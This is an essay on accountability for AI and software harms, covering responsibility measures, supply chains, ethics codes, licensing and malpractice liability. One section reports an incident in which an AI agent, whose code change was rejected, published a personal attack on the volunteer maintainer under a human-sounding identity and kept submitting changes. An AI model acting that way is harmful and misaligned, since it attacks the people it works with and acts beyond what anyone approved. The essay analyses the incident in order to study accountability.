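The next barrier is the belief that **bugs** are inevitable. Programmers have long treated errors as a natural hazard of large programs that nobody has to answer for. But a certain kind of error stops seeming inevitable once programmers have a tool that finds it, and leaving one in then looks careless. Machine learning has strengthened the belief that errors are inevitable, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Suppose a developer promises that its skin cancer detector is 94% accurate. Over 10,000 patients it will be wrong about 600 times, and the developer can say that it expected those errors. If accuracy then falls to 90%, the developer can blame the additional 400 errors on a bug, when the cause may be that it tested the detector on the wrong patients.

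People also use **the computer as a scapegoat**, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A company can also blame a convenient person, such as the user. In machine learning, a developer may blame the mathematics by pointing out that the system's errors stayed within a guaranteed rate, as if nobody had decided to accept that rate. A developer may also blame chance for a missed tumour, because changing only the order in which a tumour detector receives its training examples can have a surprisingly large effect on how well it works. But a modeller could have trained the detector several times and checked how much the results varied.

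A developer can switch between these excuses. If a patient won't accept that the detector was performing as promised, the developer can call the error a bug, and if that fails too, go back to citing the promised error rate.

Nissenbaum's last barrier is **ownership without liability**. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licences to deny responsibility for what the products do. Some also cite trade secrets when they refuse to let outsiders examine a system. In these cases, it may be clear to everyone who owns the product.

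Only the first barrier, many hands, depends on how many people were involved. A modeller working alone could still blame a bug or the computer, or publish the model under a licence that disclaims all liability. So giving every task a named owner would help with many hands but do little about the other barriers.

Cooper and colleagues give the encouraging example of unfair discrimination by models. Many computer scientists developed ways of training models to compensate for biased data, rather than treating the discrimination as unavoidable, and researchers came to expect modellers to look for it. The same could happen with false alarms on quiet wards. Cooper and colleagues also recommend auditing each stage of a model's development separately, because an audit of the finished product may show that something is wrong without showing where it went wrong.

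### Beyond the next company in the chain

An audit of each stage is fairly easy to arrange when one company runs every stage. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that one company often no longer does. Many companies rent hosted models from a provider, and data passes between organisations every time somebody uses the product. For example, one company's service might detect a face in a video and send it to a second service, which identifies the person and prompts a third to raise an alert. If the video contains no face, the other two services are not used. Because the organisations involved can differ from one use to the next, an inquiry may not be able to identify who contributed to a particular harm from a list of suppliers made on the day of purchase.

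Even the companies in a supply chain may not know who else is in it. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its own chain. It generally knows its immediate suppliers and customers, and perhaps the organisations they deal with, but little more. This makes it hard to assess risks before anyone gets hurt, because the provider does not know where people will use its model and the customer does not know how the provider built it. The company and the hospital in the invented case could have exchanged their figures, but with four more companies between them, neither would have known whom to ask. Engineers who regard everything outside their own part as someone else's concern are also unlikely to seek this information.

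Some organisations in a supply chain have far more power than others. Cobbe and colleagues found that many chains depend on a few providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each with so many customers that losing almost any one of them would do it little harm. A small company that builds its product on one of these services usually has to accept the provider's contract or go without the service. In that contract, the provider also disclaims responsibility for what customers do with the service.

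This is Nissenbaum's "ownership without liability", with an important difference. In the 1990s, software companies sold disks and could do little about how customers used them. A company that hosts its model keeps much more control, so it has a weaker excuse. Such a provider may be right that it is one contributor among hundreds, but the number of contributors doesn't measure how much of the outcome it controlled.

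Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must, and that companies could record where their data goes. They admit that checking customers reveals only a step or two of the chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents instead. They started with 36 makers of large models, collected more than 13,000 documents and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations, though more than half appear in it only once or twice.

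A hospital might learn from a map like this that its supplier relies on a certain model. But private deals seldom appear in public documents, and the map shows organisations rather than people. An inquiry could use it to decide which companies to question, but would still have to find out who chose the warning setting.

### When sharing dilutes responsibility

Suppose an inquiry does discover what everyone did. It is tempting to think that each person is then less responsible the more of them there were. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that shows when this is true:

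Degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this person's act. If the act was not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0.

Suppose all five of the software company's directors vote to release the hospital tool, when three votes would have been enough. No director could have stopped the release alone. But if two of the others had voted against it, the result would have been 3 to 2, and any one of the remaining three could have stopped it. So *k* is 2, and each director's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

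The hospital death is different. Suppose the modeller left the table of expected warnings out of the instructions, a manager cancelled the trial, and a senior nurse stopped the routine checks on patients, and that any one of these safeguards would have saved the patient. The death then depends on what the modeller did without anything else having to change, so *k* is 0 and the modeller's degree of responsibility is 1. The same is true of the manager and the nurse. If a fourth person had also neglected a safeguard that would have worked, all four would have a degree of 1.

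| Case | *k* | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Directors vote 5 to 0 for release | 2 | 1/3 for each director |
| Directors vote 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 for each director in favour, 0 for the one against |
| Directors vote 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 for each director in favour, 0 for the two against |
| Three people each neglect a safeguard that would have prevented the death | 0 | 1 for each person |
| Two people each make a mistake that would have silenced the tool without the other | 1 | 1/2 for each person |

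Responsibility is diluted when people's combined actions were more than enough to cause the harm, as in the 5 to 0 vote, but not when several people each missed a chance to prevent it. Safety arrangements usually consist of layers, each meant to catch what the others miss, so many failures in AI supply chains should be of the second kind. In those cases, the existence of later checks is a poor excuse for missing a problem.

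The modeller's degree of responsibility depends on whether the safeguard would have worked. Suppose the table of expected warnings would have saved the patient only if the manager had read it, and the manager never read instructions. The manager's habit would also have had to change, so the modeller's degree falls to 1/2. If nobody could have acted on the table whatever the manager did, the degree falls to 0. A modeller early in the chain can often argue this way, because a warning helps only if people further along pay attention to it.

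The degrees add up to 3 for the neglected safeguards and 5/3 for the unanimous vote. Because these totals are not 1, a court could not use the degrees as shares to divide damages.

Degrees of responsibility also have odd consequences. A modeller whose mistake silences the tool has a degree of 1. If a colleague has made another mistake that would have silenced it anyway, the modeller's degree drops to 1/2, even though the modeller behaved no better. More carelessness in a team can therefore lower each member's degree of responsibility.

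A person's degree of responsibility can also depend on which alternatives we treat as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a vote in which one person controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first person has to cast all 1,000 votes the same way, the other person's vote can never matter. But if the 1,000 votes can be split evenly, the single vote decides the result, and the person who cast it has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. No formula can determine whether such a split was realistic. In a company, someone who knows how it works has to judge whether the founder might ever have hesitated enough for a junior modeller's opinion to count.

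Chockler and Halpern's formula leaves out people's intentions and the other options they had, so they do not claim that it measures moral responsibility. They give the example of President Truman, who was plainly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### Blame and what people believed

The degree of responsibility also does not account for what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*. This is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

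In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and none of them knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

One of the five directors thinks there is a 20% chance that releasing the tool will lead to a death, and she is sure that everyone will vote to release it. Her degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07. If she had expected a 3 to 2 vote with herself in the majority, it would be 0.2 × 1, or 0.2.

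Perhaps the board papers included a warning about quiet wards, and she had not read them. If reading them would have raised her estimate from 20% to 60%, her degree of blame for the unanimous vote becomes 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so people still have to argue about which one to use.

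It is hard to accept that the director deserves only a third as much blame because she expected her colleagues to agree with her, even though her vote did seem less likely to matter. If all five directors reason this way, a board can reduce everyone's blame by routinely voting unanimously, without making patients any safer. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses a starker example, in which two assassins shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, yet both are clearly responsible. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which seems too low for murder.

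### Can a group make sure that someone is always responsible?

The example of the assassins comes from Braham and van Hees. On their account, a person who can act intentionally and tell right from wrong is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and could have done something else that was less likely to contribute to it, even if they could not have prevented it. Each director could have voted against the release, just as each assassin could have held fire, so on this account directors are not excused because the release would have passed without their vote.

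Even with this easier test, there can be outcomes for which nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call these *responsibility voids*. Two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each has to choose between a station and a café without knowing what the other will do, and they choose differently. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a better option. (Both were rather careless when they made the appointment, but that was an earlier decision.)

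Responsibility can also be *fragmented*, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. A department's hiring committee has three candidates: Alice and Ben, who work on the theory of voting, and Charlie, who works on economic statistics. The vote is tied, and the chair decides in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, but not for its hiring a man. For a member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

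Braham and van Hees prove that if a way of making decisions never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, then one person, whom they call a dictator, can force any outcome, whatever everyone else does. A group without a dictator can still avoid voids, so that someone is always responsible, if it accepts fragmentation. They recommend this approach.

Fragmenting responsibility seems quite reasonable in the hospital case, since the modeller, the company and the hospital each made a different decision. But it makes the case harder for outsiders to judge, because they have to work out which decision mattered most, and everyone involved has a reason to play down their own. A family that asks who is responsible for a death may not be satisfied if three parties each accept responsibility only for their own decision.

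The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a simple vote on whether to release a model.
- Only individuals can be responsible, never a company or a committee as such.
- Every feature of an outcome counts, including trivial ones.
- People understand how the decision works, and all their options are reasonable ones. Nobody has to risk their career to vote against something.

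Even then, the theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation could occur under some combination of choices, and that combination might be very unlikely. For AI, the assumption that only individuals can be responsible matters most. If a company can be responsible in its own right, some of the voids may disappear, and the law already treats companies as if they can be.

Beckers also points out that Braham and van Hees treat everyone's choices as leading directly to the outcome, and so cannot properly represent one person's act working through another's. Nearly everything a modeller does takes effect through other people. Beckers thinks that people should try first to make the harm less likely, and only then to make their own part in it less likely. The order matters to a modeller thinking of leaving a dangerous project. Resigning makes the modeller less likely to contribute to the harm, but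 if a more careless person takes over, the harm becomes more likely.

### Sign-offs and missing assignments

A fairly ordinary approval process can produce something very like a responsibility void. Suppose a company will release a tool if a three-person committee agrees, by separate majority votes, that it is accurate, that its instructions are clear, and that it is legal. The engineer objects only to its accuracy, the nurse only to its instructions, and the lawyer only to its legality. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a tool that all three members think it should not release.

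The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that in cases like this none of the members is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees disagree, because the engineer could have stopped the release by also voting against the instructions. They think such tactical voting can be a reasonable option. But a safety process that relied on engineers calling clear instructions unclear would be strange. A simpler solution is to add a final vote on whether to release the tool. All three members would then vote no, and if they voted yes instead, they would be responsible for the release.

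Sometimes no one is directly responsible for a harm because no one was given the job of preventing it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organisers assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If they assigned it to no one, the person in charge of assigning papers is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. Jiang and Naumov prove that when people act one after another, each acts only once, and each knows what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible for an avoidable harm at some level. That person may be responsible for the harm itself, for the absence of anyone responsible for the harm, or for the absence of anyone responsible for that absence.

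People in a real supply chain often do not know what others have done before them, so the proof does not apply directly. The idea is still useful. If every engineer and product manager thought somebody else had checked the tool on quiet wards, an inquiry can ask who had the authority to assign that check.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

*No One to Blame* claims, more pessimistically, that in some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems, accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort". The researchers analysed 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical specialists and the rest working in law or on the social side of AI. They listed 20 conditions under which they say accountability fails, and wrote a question to detect each one. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, free software that people use to run AI agents on their own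 computers, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

Much of their evidence comes from an incident in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a well-known free charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. It had accounts on several websites under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments they saw sided with the agent. The agent posted an apology and carried straight on submitting changes to other projects.

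This looked hopeless because OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaims all liability, and nobody can turn the agents off centrally. The sequence from the proposed change to the published attack was also too fast for anyone to step in.

*No One to Blame* uses "regardless of effort" to mean that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, but it explains that the arrangement can often change. A company can solve some of the problems by giving people clear responsibilities. Others would need new laws or different commercial incentives, which powerful companies may resist. The only conditions no reform could remove are those that concern the AI itself, which cannot experience punishment or remorse.

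The claim is either false or close to a truism, because changing the arrangement is a form of effort. If we take it as fixed that nobody can identify the person running an agent, then of course nobody can question that person. But a website could require the owner of every automated account to register, which would have given the volunteer someone to complain to on the first day. It may be impossible to punish an agent, but people can still hold a human to account for running it.

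The incident also shows that a person can be responsible for harm even when they are hard to find. Somebody had started the agent and let it publish without asking for approval. If requiring approval would have stopped the attack, that person's degree of responsibility was 1 throughout the week when nobody knew who they were.

The figure of 17 out of 20 sounds worse than it is, because at least three of the conditions would be present for any AI system today: it is not a legal person, it is not a natural person, and it cannot understand or experience consequences. The hospital's warning tool meets all three, yet the company that sold it would be easy to find. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a single, unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources.

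Before buying an AI tool, a hospital could ask whether a specific person answers for any harm it does, whether that person has the power to intervene, and whether those answers will still be true after the tool's next update.

### Young's forward-looking responsibility

Everyone discussed so far has looked back from a harm to the people who caused it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this approach fails for harms that arise from many people acting normally. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers look for low prices, shops look for cheap suppliers, and factory owners cut costs to keep their contracts. Each may be following accepted rules, yet together they keep garment workers in terrible conditions.

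Young argued that if we look only for culprits, we may find a few and then treat everyone else as uninvolved. Under her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions help sustain an injustice shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people usually have to act together to meet it. How much each should do depends on their power to change the situation, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can organise with others.

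Her approach suits some problems in AI well. Many modellers might use arrest records as a stand-in for crime because the records are available and competitors use them too. A modeller who refuses alone may lose the work to someone else without helping anybody. If modellers at several companies refused together, they could change what police forces are able to buy. The police forces have more power than any modeller, so they should do more. The people whom the police stop most often have the strongest interest in change, so on Young's view even they share responsibility for bringing it about, though she does not blame them.

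Young did not mean her model to replace blame where someone has clearly done wrong, and it would be a poor answer to a single death. The patient's family would have good reason to feel insulted if the hospital, the company and the modeller all said they shared a responsibility to improve how hospitals buy software.

In her foreword to Young's last book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep neglecting a forward-looking responsibility eventually deserve blame. This seems right. When modellers first learn that tools like theirs produce many false alarms on quiet wards, it may be unfair to blame any one of them for the industry's habit of leaving that out of the instructions, but it stops being unfair if they have all known for five years and none of them has raised it with a manager.

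## Professional standards: codes, licensing and malpractice

One way to correct a bad practice across an industry is for practitioners to agree on a rule against it and discipline anyone who breaks it. Doctors, engineers and actuaries do this, with mixed success. Modellers have several codes of ethics, but someone who ignores all of them can still train a warning tool for a hospital.

### What makes an occupation a profession

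"Profession" can mean almost any skilled job. In the narrower sense that matters here, a profession has four features:

- It controls who may do the work, usually through exams and licences.
- Its members share a *standard of care*, the level of caution that others can expect from a competent person in that role.
- Some body can discipline members and stop the worst of them from working.
- Members owe the public a duty that can override an employer's instructions.

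Modellers are more like engineers and actuaries than like doctors, because they mostly work for organisations and seldom meet the people their work affects. Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, are themselves a kind of modeller. The table gives the rough position in the United States.

| | Doctors | Licensed engineers | Actuaries | Modellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Nobody may practise without a licence | Only a licence holder may approve certain plans, such as those for a bridge | Anyone may do the calculations, but insurers need a qualified actuary to sign some of them | Anyone an employer will hire |
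| Standard of care | What competent doctors customarily do | Usually ordinary reasonable care, alongside technical standards | Written standards, including one on models | Whatever the employer requires |
| Discipline | State boards can withdraw a licence | State boards can withdraw a licence | Professional bodies can expel members | An employer can dismiss them; a society can expel them, but they can go on working |
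| Duty to the public | The patient's interests come first | Public safety comes first, even if an employer objects | Members share the profession's responsibility to the public | Voluntary codes put the public good first |

Licensing is less common among engineers than the engineers' column suggests. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so someone who designs car brakes generally doesn't need a licence, unlike someone who designs bridges. A modeller at a software company is in much the same position as the brake designer.

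Actuaries are a more useful comparison. An American standard on modelling that took effect in 2020 requires them to consider whether a model suits its intended purpose. An actuary who relies on somebody else's model should try to understand its purpose and weaknesses, and should disclose the reliance if they cannot. Under a similar rule, somebody at the second hospital in the invented case would have had to ask what kind of wards the company had tested its tool on. The rule works because it applies to the person who uses the model for a particular purpose, regardless of who trained it.

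### What the codes ask of modellers

The best-known code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society. It dates from 1972, and the society revised it in 1992 and 2018. According to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, one of the main differences between the last two versions is how they treat unintended consequences, because a program's effects now spread much further than they used to. Under the code, people who cause harm unintentionally should undo or reduce it as far as they can.

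*ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* highlights the code's demand for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should keep reassessing it in use or not deploy it. A modeller who deploys such a system is therefore still expected to monitor it for harms that could not have been foreseen. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* reports that leaders must also take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure.

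The principles in the ACM's code are deliberately loose. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the drafters replaced the term "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because they wanted to guide people's thinking rather than give them rules to follow unthinkingly. They also wanted the principles to apply to all computing professionals, including non-members. But the society's harshest penalty is expulsion, and it cannot penalise non-members at all. It does offer help, including worked examples and a blog to which people can send dilemmas from their own jobs.

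The American Statistical Association's ethical guidelines similarly cover anyone who does statistical work, whatever their job title, and so include most modellers. Under them, practitioners should know where their data came from and whether it is fit for the purpose, disclose the limits of their methods, and refuse to mislead people even under pressure. In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society and the actuaries' professional body published a guide to ethical data science in 2019, also voluntary, which includes avoiding harm and maintaining human oversight.

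Chance's *Who is Accountable for Data Bias?*, an article in the American association's magazine, proposes dividing responsibility for a model's later use by stage of work. Each person answers for the effects of their own stage and checks what they received from the stage before. The model's maker sets limits on its use, and its users stay within them. In the hospital case, that would have meant comparing the company's test patients with the hospital's own.

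Knowledge of a system's limits often gets lost between those two people. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, mentions a system for predicting earthquakes that others adapted to predict crime. Forecasts don't affect where earthquakes happen, but sending police to a street affects where they make arrests, so the adapted system can seem to confirm its own predictions. Matthews wants builders to publicise their systems' limits so that "overzealous marketers" cannot gloss over them. Matthews also describes a 2017 statement from ACM's policy councils that holds institutions responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when the institutions cannot explain those decisions in detail. This usefully supplements a code for individuals, since the second hospital's managers probably don't think of themselves as computing professionals.

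In 2009, after the financial crisis, the financial modellers Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott published an oath for their colleagues. It is the most modest set of promises and may be the most practical. It begins with the admission that "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations." Those who take it promise not to give users false comfort about a model's accuracy, and to spell out its assumptions and oversights. They acknowledge that their work may have enormous effects, many of them beyond their comprehension, but they do not promise to prevent harm.

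This promise requires less of modellers than the ACM code does, but it is much easier to check. Anyone can quickly see whether the instructions included the expected share of false warnings, while people can argue for years about whether a modeller did enough to avoid harm. Even a junior employee can keep the promise, at least in what they tell their manager.

### Certificates that the law does not require

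Data scientists can already get certificates. In 2022 a group of British bodies, including the Royal Statistical Society and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began certifying people who showed they had the right skills and experience and agreed to a code of conduct. In the United States, INFORMS, a society for operations research and analytics, runs an exam for analysts.

These schemes reach only people who choose to apply. Neither country requires a certificate to train a model, and a hospital can buy a tool without asking whether anyone who built it has one. An American exam in software engineering suggests there may be little demand for such credentials. The national body that sets engineering exams introduced it in 2013 as a step towards a full licence, and stopped offering it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers could do the same work without a licence,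 so they had little reason to take the exam.

A large buyer could make certification worth having without any new law. For example, a national health service could buy warning tools only from companies where a certified modeller has approved the testing.

### Whether reading a code changes anything

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it influences them in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* Their participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, who imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with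 a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most taken from real questions on a programmers' forum, and chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not have it.

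Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may have known which answer looked bad.

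With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect and would usually have missed a difference of less than 20 percentage points. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action, but even this gap was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, also found no measurable effect on the answers in a later and larger test. Their randomised trial involved 225 IT students and professionals and used a multimedia presentation of the 2018 code. They describe their method as passive and suggest that more active teaching might work better.

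Both experiments measured what people said they would do soon after a brief look at a code. They are fairly good evidence that handing a code to a new employee achieves little, but much weaker evidence about whether appealing to a code helps in an argument. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, the 1992 version helped the public to judge practitioners and was useful in legal disputes. An engineer trying to delay a release can at least cite a code to show a manager that the objection is more than a personal scruple.

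### What has changed inside companies

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) complained that engineers received no systematic education in ethics and had no organisational backing for raising concerns. The first part is now less true. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies deal with fairness, privacy, safety and similar matters. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, but more recent studies found much wider awareness. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

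Companies have created specialised jobs, such as responsible-AI data scientist. Before 2022, a developer might discover by chance, or from a newspaper report, that a model was biased. Since 2023, several studies have described companies that routinely test for bias, and a few that count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies found that people lacked the expertise or training to do this work well, including some whose job it was. Some tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although other columns, such as occupation, can reveal much the same thing. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what they meant, then cited the results as proof that the model was fair.

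More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their tests into other people's deadlines. It was sometimes unclear who should write the documentation. Start-ups could generally offer the least support. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, which drew on seven interviews and 51 survey responses, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) similarly found that companies had ethical guidelines but did not build them into daily work.

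Most of the evidence in the review comes from interviews, in which people may exaggerate their own virtue and their employer's neglect. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, only nine included participants from Asia, and most examined older kinds of model rather than chatbots and agents. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, one of the companies with the most at stake, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

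Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and reviews that satisfy a regulator but don't change its products. New job titles can be symbolic in the same way, as when a responsible AI specialist looks like a member of a profession but has no authority to delay a release.

### The case for malpractice liability

A court could give professional standards more force than an employer does. *Malpractice* is negligence by a member of a recognised profession. In American courts, a jury can normally decide that a whole industry's customs were careless, but in a malpractice case it decides only whether the defendant departed from customary practice. Expert witnesses usually have to explain the custom, and an approach used by a respectable minority of practitioners is acceptable. A professional cannot use a contract clause to escape malpractice claims.

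Courts in the United States have almost always refused to treat software engineers this way, according to Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018). Tobey thought the matter might need another look because AI was starting to replace doctors and lawyers, who do face malpractice claims. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether the people who build the models should face them too. The argument for malpractice liability goes roughly like this:

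1. In some fields the science is uncertain, so practitioners have to rely on judgement and competent people disagree.
2. Because of that uncertainty, even competent practitioners will sometimes cause serious harm.
3. Society cannot do without the work.
4. Jurors who see only the harm will tend to blame competent practitioners, which could drive them out of work that society needs. Protecting practitioners from all claims would let incompetent ones escape.
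5. So courts should judge practitioners in these fields by the customs of the field.

Choi points out that courts developed malpractice law when medicine was a quarrelsome, low-prestige occupation with little settled training or ethics. On this view, courts could treat modellers as a profession before they became one in the ordinary sense. The argument does not rely on licences or codes.

Choi thinks conventional software developers meet all three conditions but is less sure about modellers. Modellers use judgement when they choose data and settings, often by trial and error. But they also copy a great deal from what has worked before, and they can measure a model's errors more easily than a programmer can count the bugs in a large program. Experts may therefore come to agree on much of what modellers should do. Modellers easily meet the second condition, since every model makes mistakes.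 Choi doubts that they meet the third, because in 2024 people could still manage without most of what AI offered.

For now, Choi prefers strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Choi draws a comparison with early aviation, which an influential 1938 summary of American law classed as ultrahazardous, partly because aeroplanes were hard to control and partly because they were not yet an essential means of transport. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend each other's work, agreed with Choi about the near term. Choi expects courts eventually to use malpractice for the parts of modelling that depend on judgement, and ordinary negligence for the parts on which experts agree.

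The doubt about the third condition already looks outdated for some uses of AI. Hundreds of American hospitals now use Epic's sepsis model, for example. The condition is better judged for each use than for AI as a whole, because a hospital might struggle without its sepsis alarms, while nobody would suffer much if a model for ranking car-loan leads disappeared.

Malpractice law can protect modellers, which may disappoint people who want them held to a higher standard. Suppose no company includes a table of expected false warnings in its instructions. In an ordinary negligence case, a patient's family could argue that the table would have taken a few minutes and that the whole industry was careless to leave it out. In a malpractice case, the modeller could win by showing that nobody includes one. In many states, the family would also need a member of the profession to certify that the claim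 had merit before a court would hear it.

Choi accepts that professionals may protect each other through a "conspiracy of silence", and defends the rule only where outsiders have no good way to judge the work. In the hospital case, this suggests that custom is a reasonable test for the choice of warning setting, because competent modellers could disagree about whether false alarms or missed patients were worse. The missing table involved no such dilemma, and a jury could understand the arithmetic, so ordinary negligence suits it better.

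A doctor's duties are also somewhat awkward to transfer to a modeller. A doctor owes a duty to a patient who has asked for help, but a modeller normally works for an employer, so a patient's family would first have to persuade a court that the modeller owed the patient any duty.

### The case for licences

Malpractice law acts after somebody is hurt. Sharma (2025) would turn AI engineering into a regulated profession beforehand, a step that Choi does not recommend. Sharma would require licences for engineers who build commercial AI products and give the profession the job of setting technical standards and policing its members. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

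1. Many harms begin with engineering decisions, such as what data to use and what to test.
2. Engineers make these decisions for companies that want to release products quickly.
3. If the law required a licence, a company could not replace an engineer who refused to do careless work with someone unlicensed.
4. Engineers who could lose their licence would have a strong reason to refuse.
5. So licences would improve decisions before anyone came to harm.

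Step 1 is true but leaves out a lot. Managers and business staff also help decide what a model predicts. In the hospital case, a deployer's managers cancelled the trial, and a licence for modellers would not have applied to them.

Step 3 is the most persuasive part of the argument. A lone engineer who objects today is easy to replace, and a licence would make replacements scarcer and give them all the same reason to object. The licence would not help if the company could find one licensed modeller willing to sign anything, so this step depends on effective discipline. Step 4 may also lead people to hide their mistakes for fear of losing their livelihood. Licensing would exclude some capable people, including many who are self-taught, and would probably make modellers more expensive for the small hospitals that most need help.

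### Whether there is enough settled knowledge to examine

In 1999 ACM's council opposed licences for software engineers because it considered them premature and thought they would not make software more reliable. A licensing exam needs settled answers, but machine learning changes faster than software did in the 1990s, so an exam on the best way to train a language model could soon be out of date.

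Disagreement among modellers about good practice is a stronger objection to licences than to malpractice liability, which exists for fields where experts disagree. But a licence can test the minimum that modellers already agree on. They agree that they should test a model on cases it has not learned from and work out how many false alarms to expect, and they know that deleting the column for sex does not remove sex bias. The studies in Deng and colleagues' review show that people in responsible jobs get some of these things wrong. An exam could catch such mistakes, but so could a decent training course, at much lower cost.

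### Borders and employers

A licensing law applies only within its own jurisdiction. A company in one country might build a hospital's tool from a model trained in a second country on data that workers in a third had labelled. No single country could license all of them, and a strict law might move the jobs elsewhere.

Countries could avoid much of this problem by copying the actuaries and licensing the person who approves a particular use, though this would be excessive for a model that recommends films. Anyone anywhere could train a medical tool, but a hospital could not use it until a licensed modeller had signed a statement that it was suitable for the hospital's wards. The modeller would often know little about how the developer had built the tool, so they would need the right to refuse whenever the developer withheld its test results. Hospitals would have to accept going without some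 attractive products as a result.

Employers are a harder problem, because most modellers who behave badly probably know what they should do. More than half of 421 software developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). In another survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 developers whose priority was meeting release deadlines said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose priority was satisfying investors. These groups are tiny, but their answers agree with the review's much larger body of evidence. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the emissions software with their managers but took them no further.

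A professional duty to the public gives an employee like this a reason to go further, but it does not replace their income if they lose their job. Unless the law also protects people who refuse or report, a licence could leave modellers worse off, facing threats from both a regulator and their employer. Licensing could also leave out many of the workplaces where employers have the most control, as the exemption for engineers in manufacturing does.

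### When AI writes the code

The existing professional codes were written for engineering done by people. AI agents now write much of the code, choose settings, run tests and summarise the results. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about programming with AI agents, argues that the duties in the codes have not changed, so developers are still accountable for what they release and must ensure adequate testing and review.

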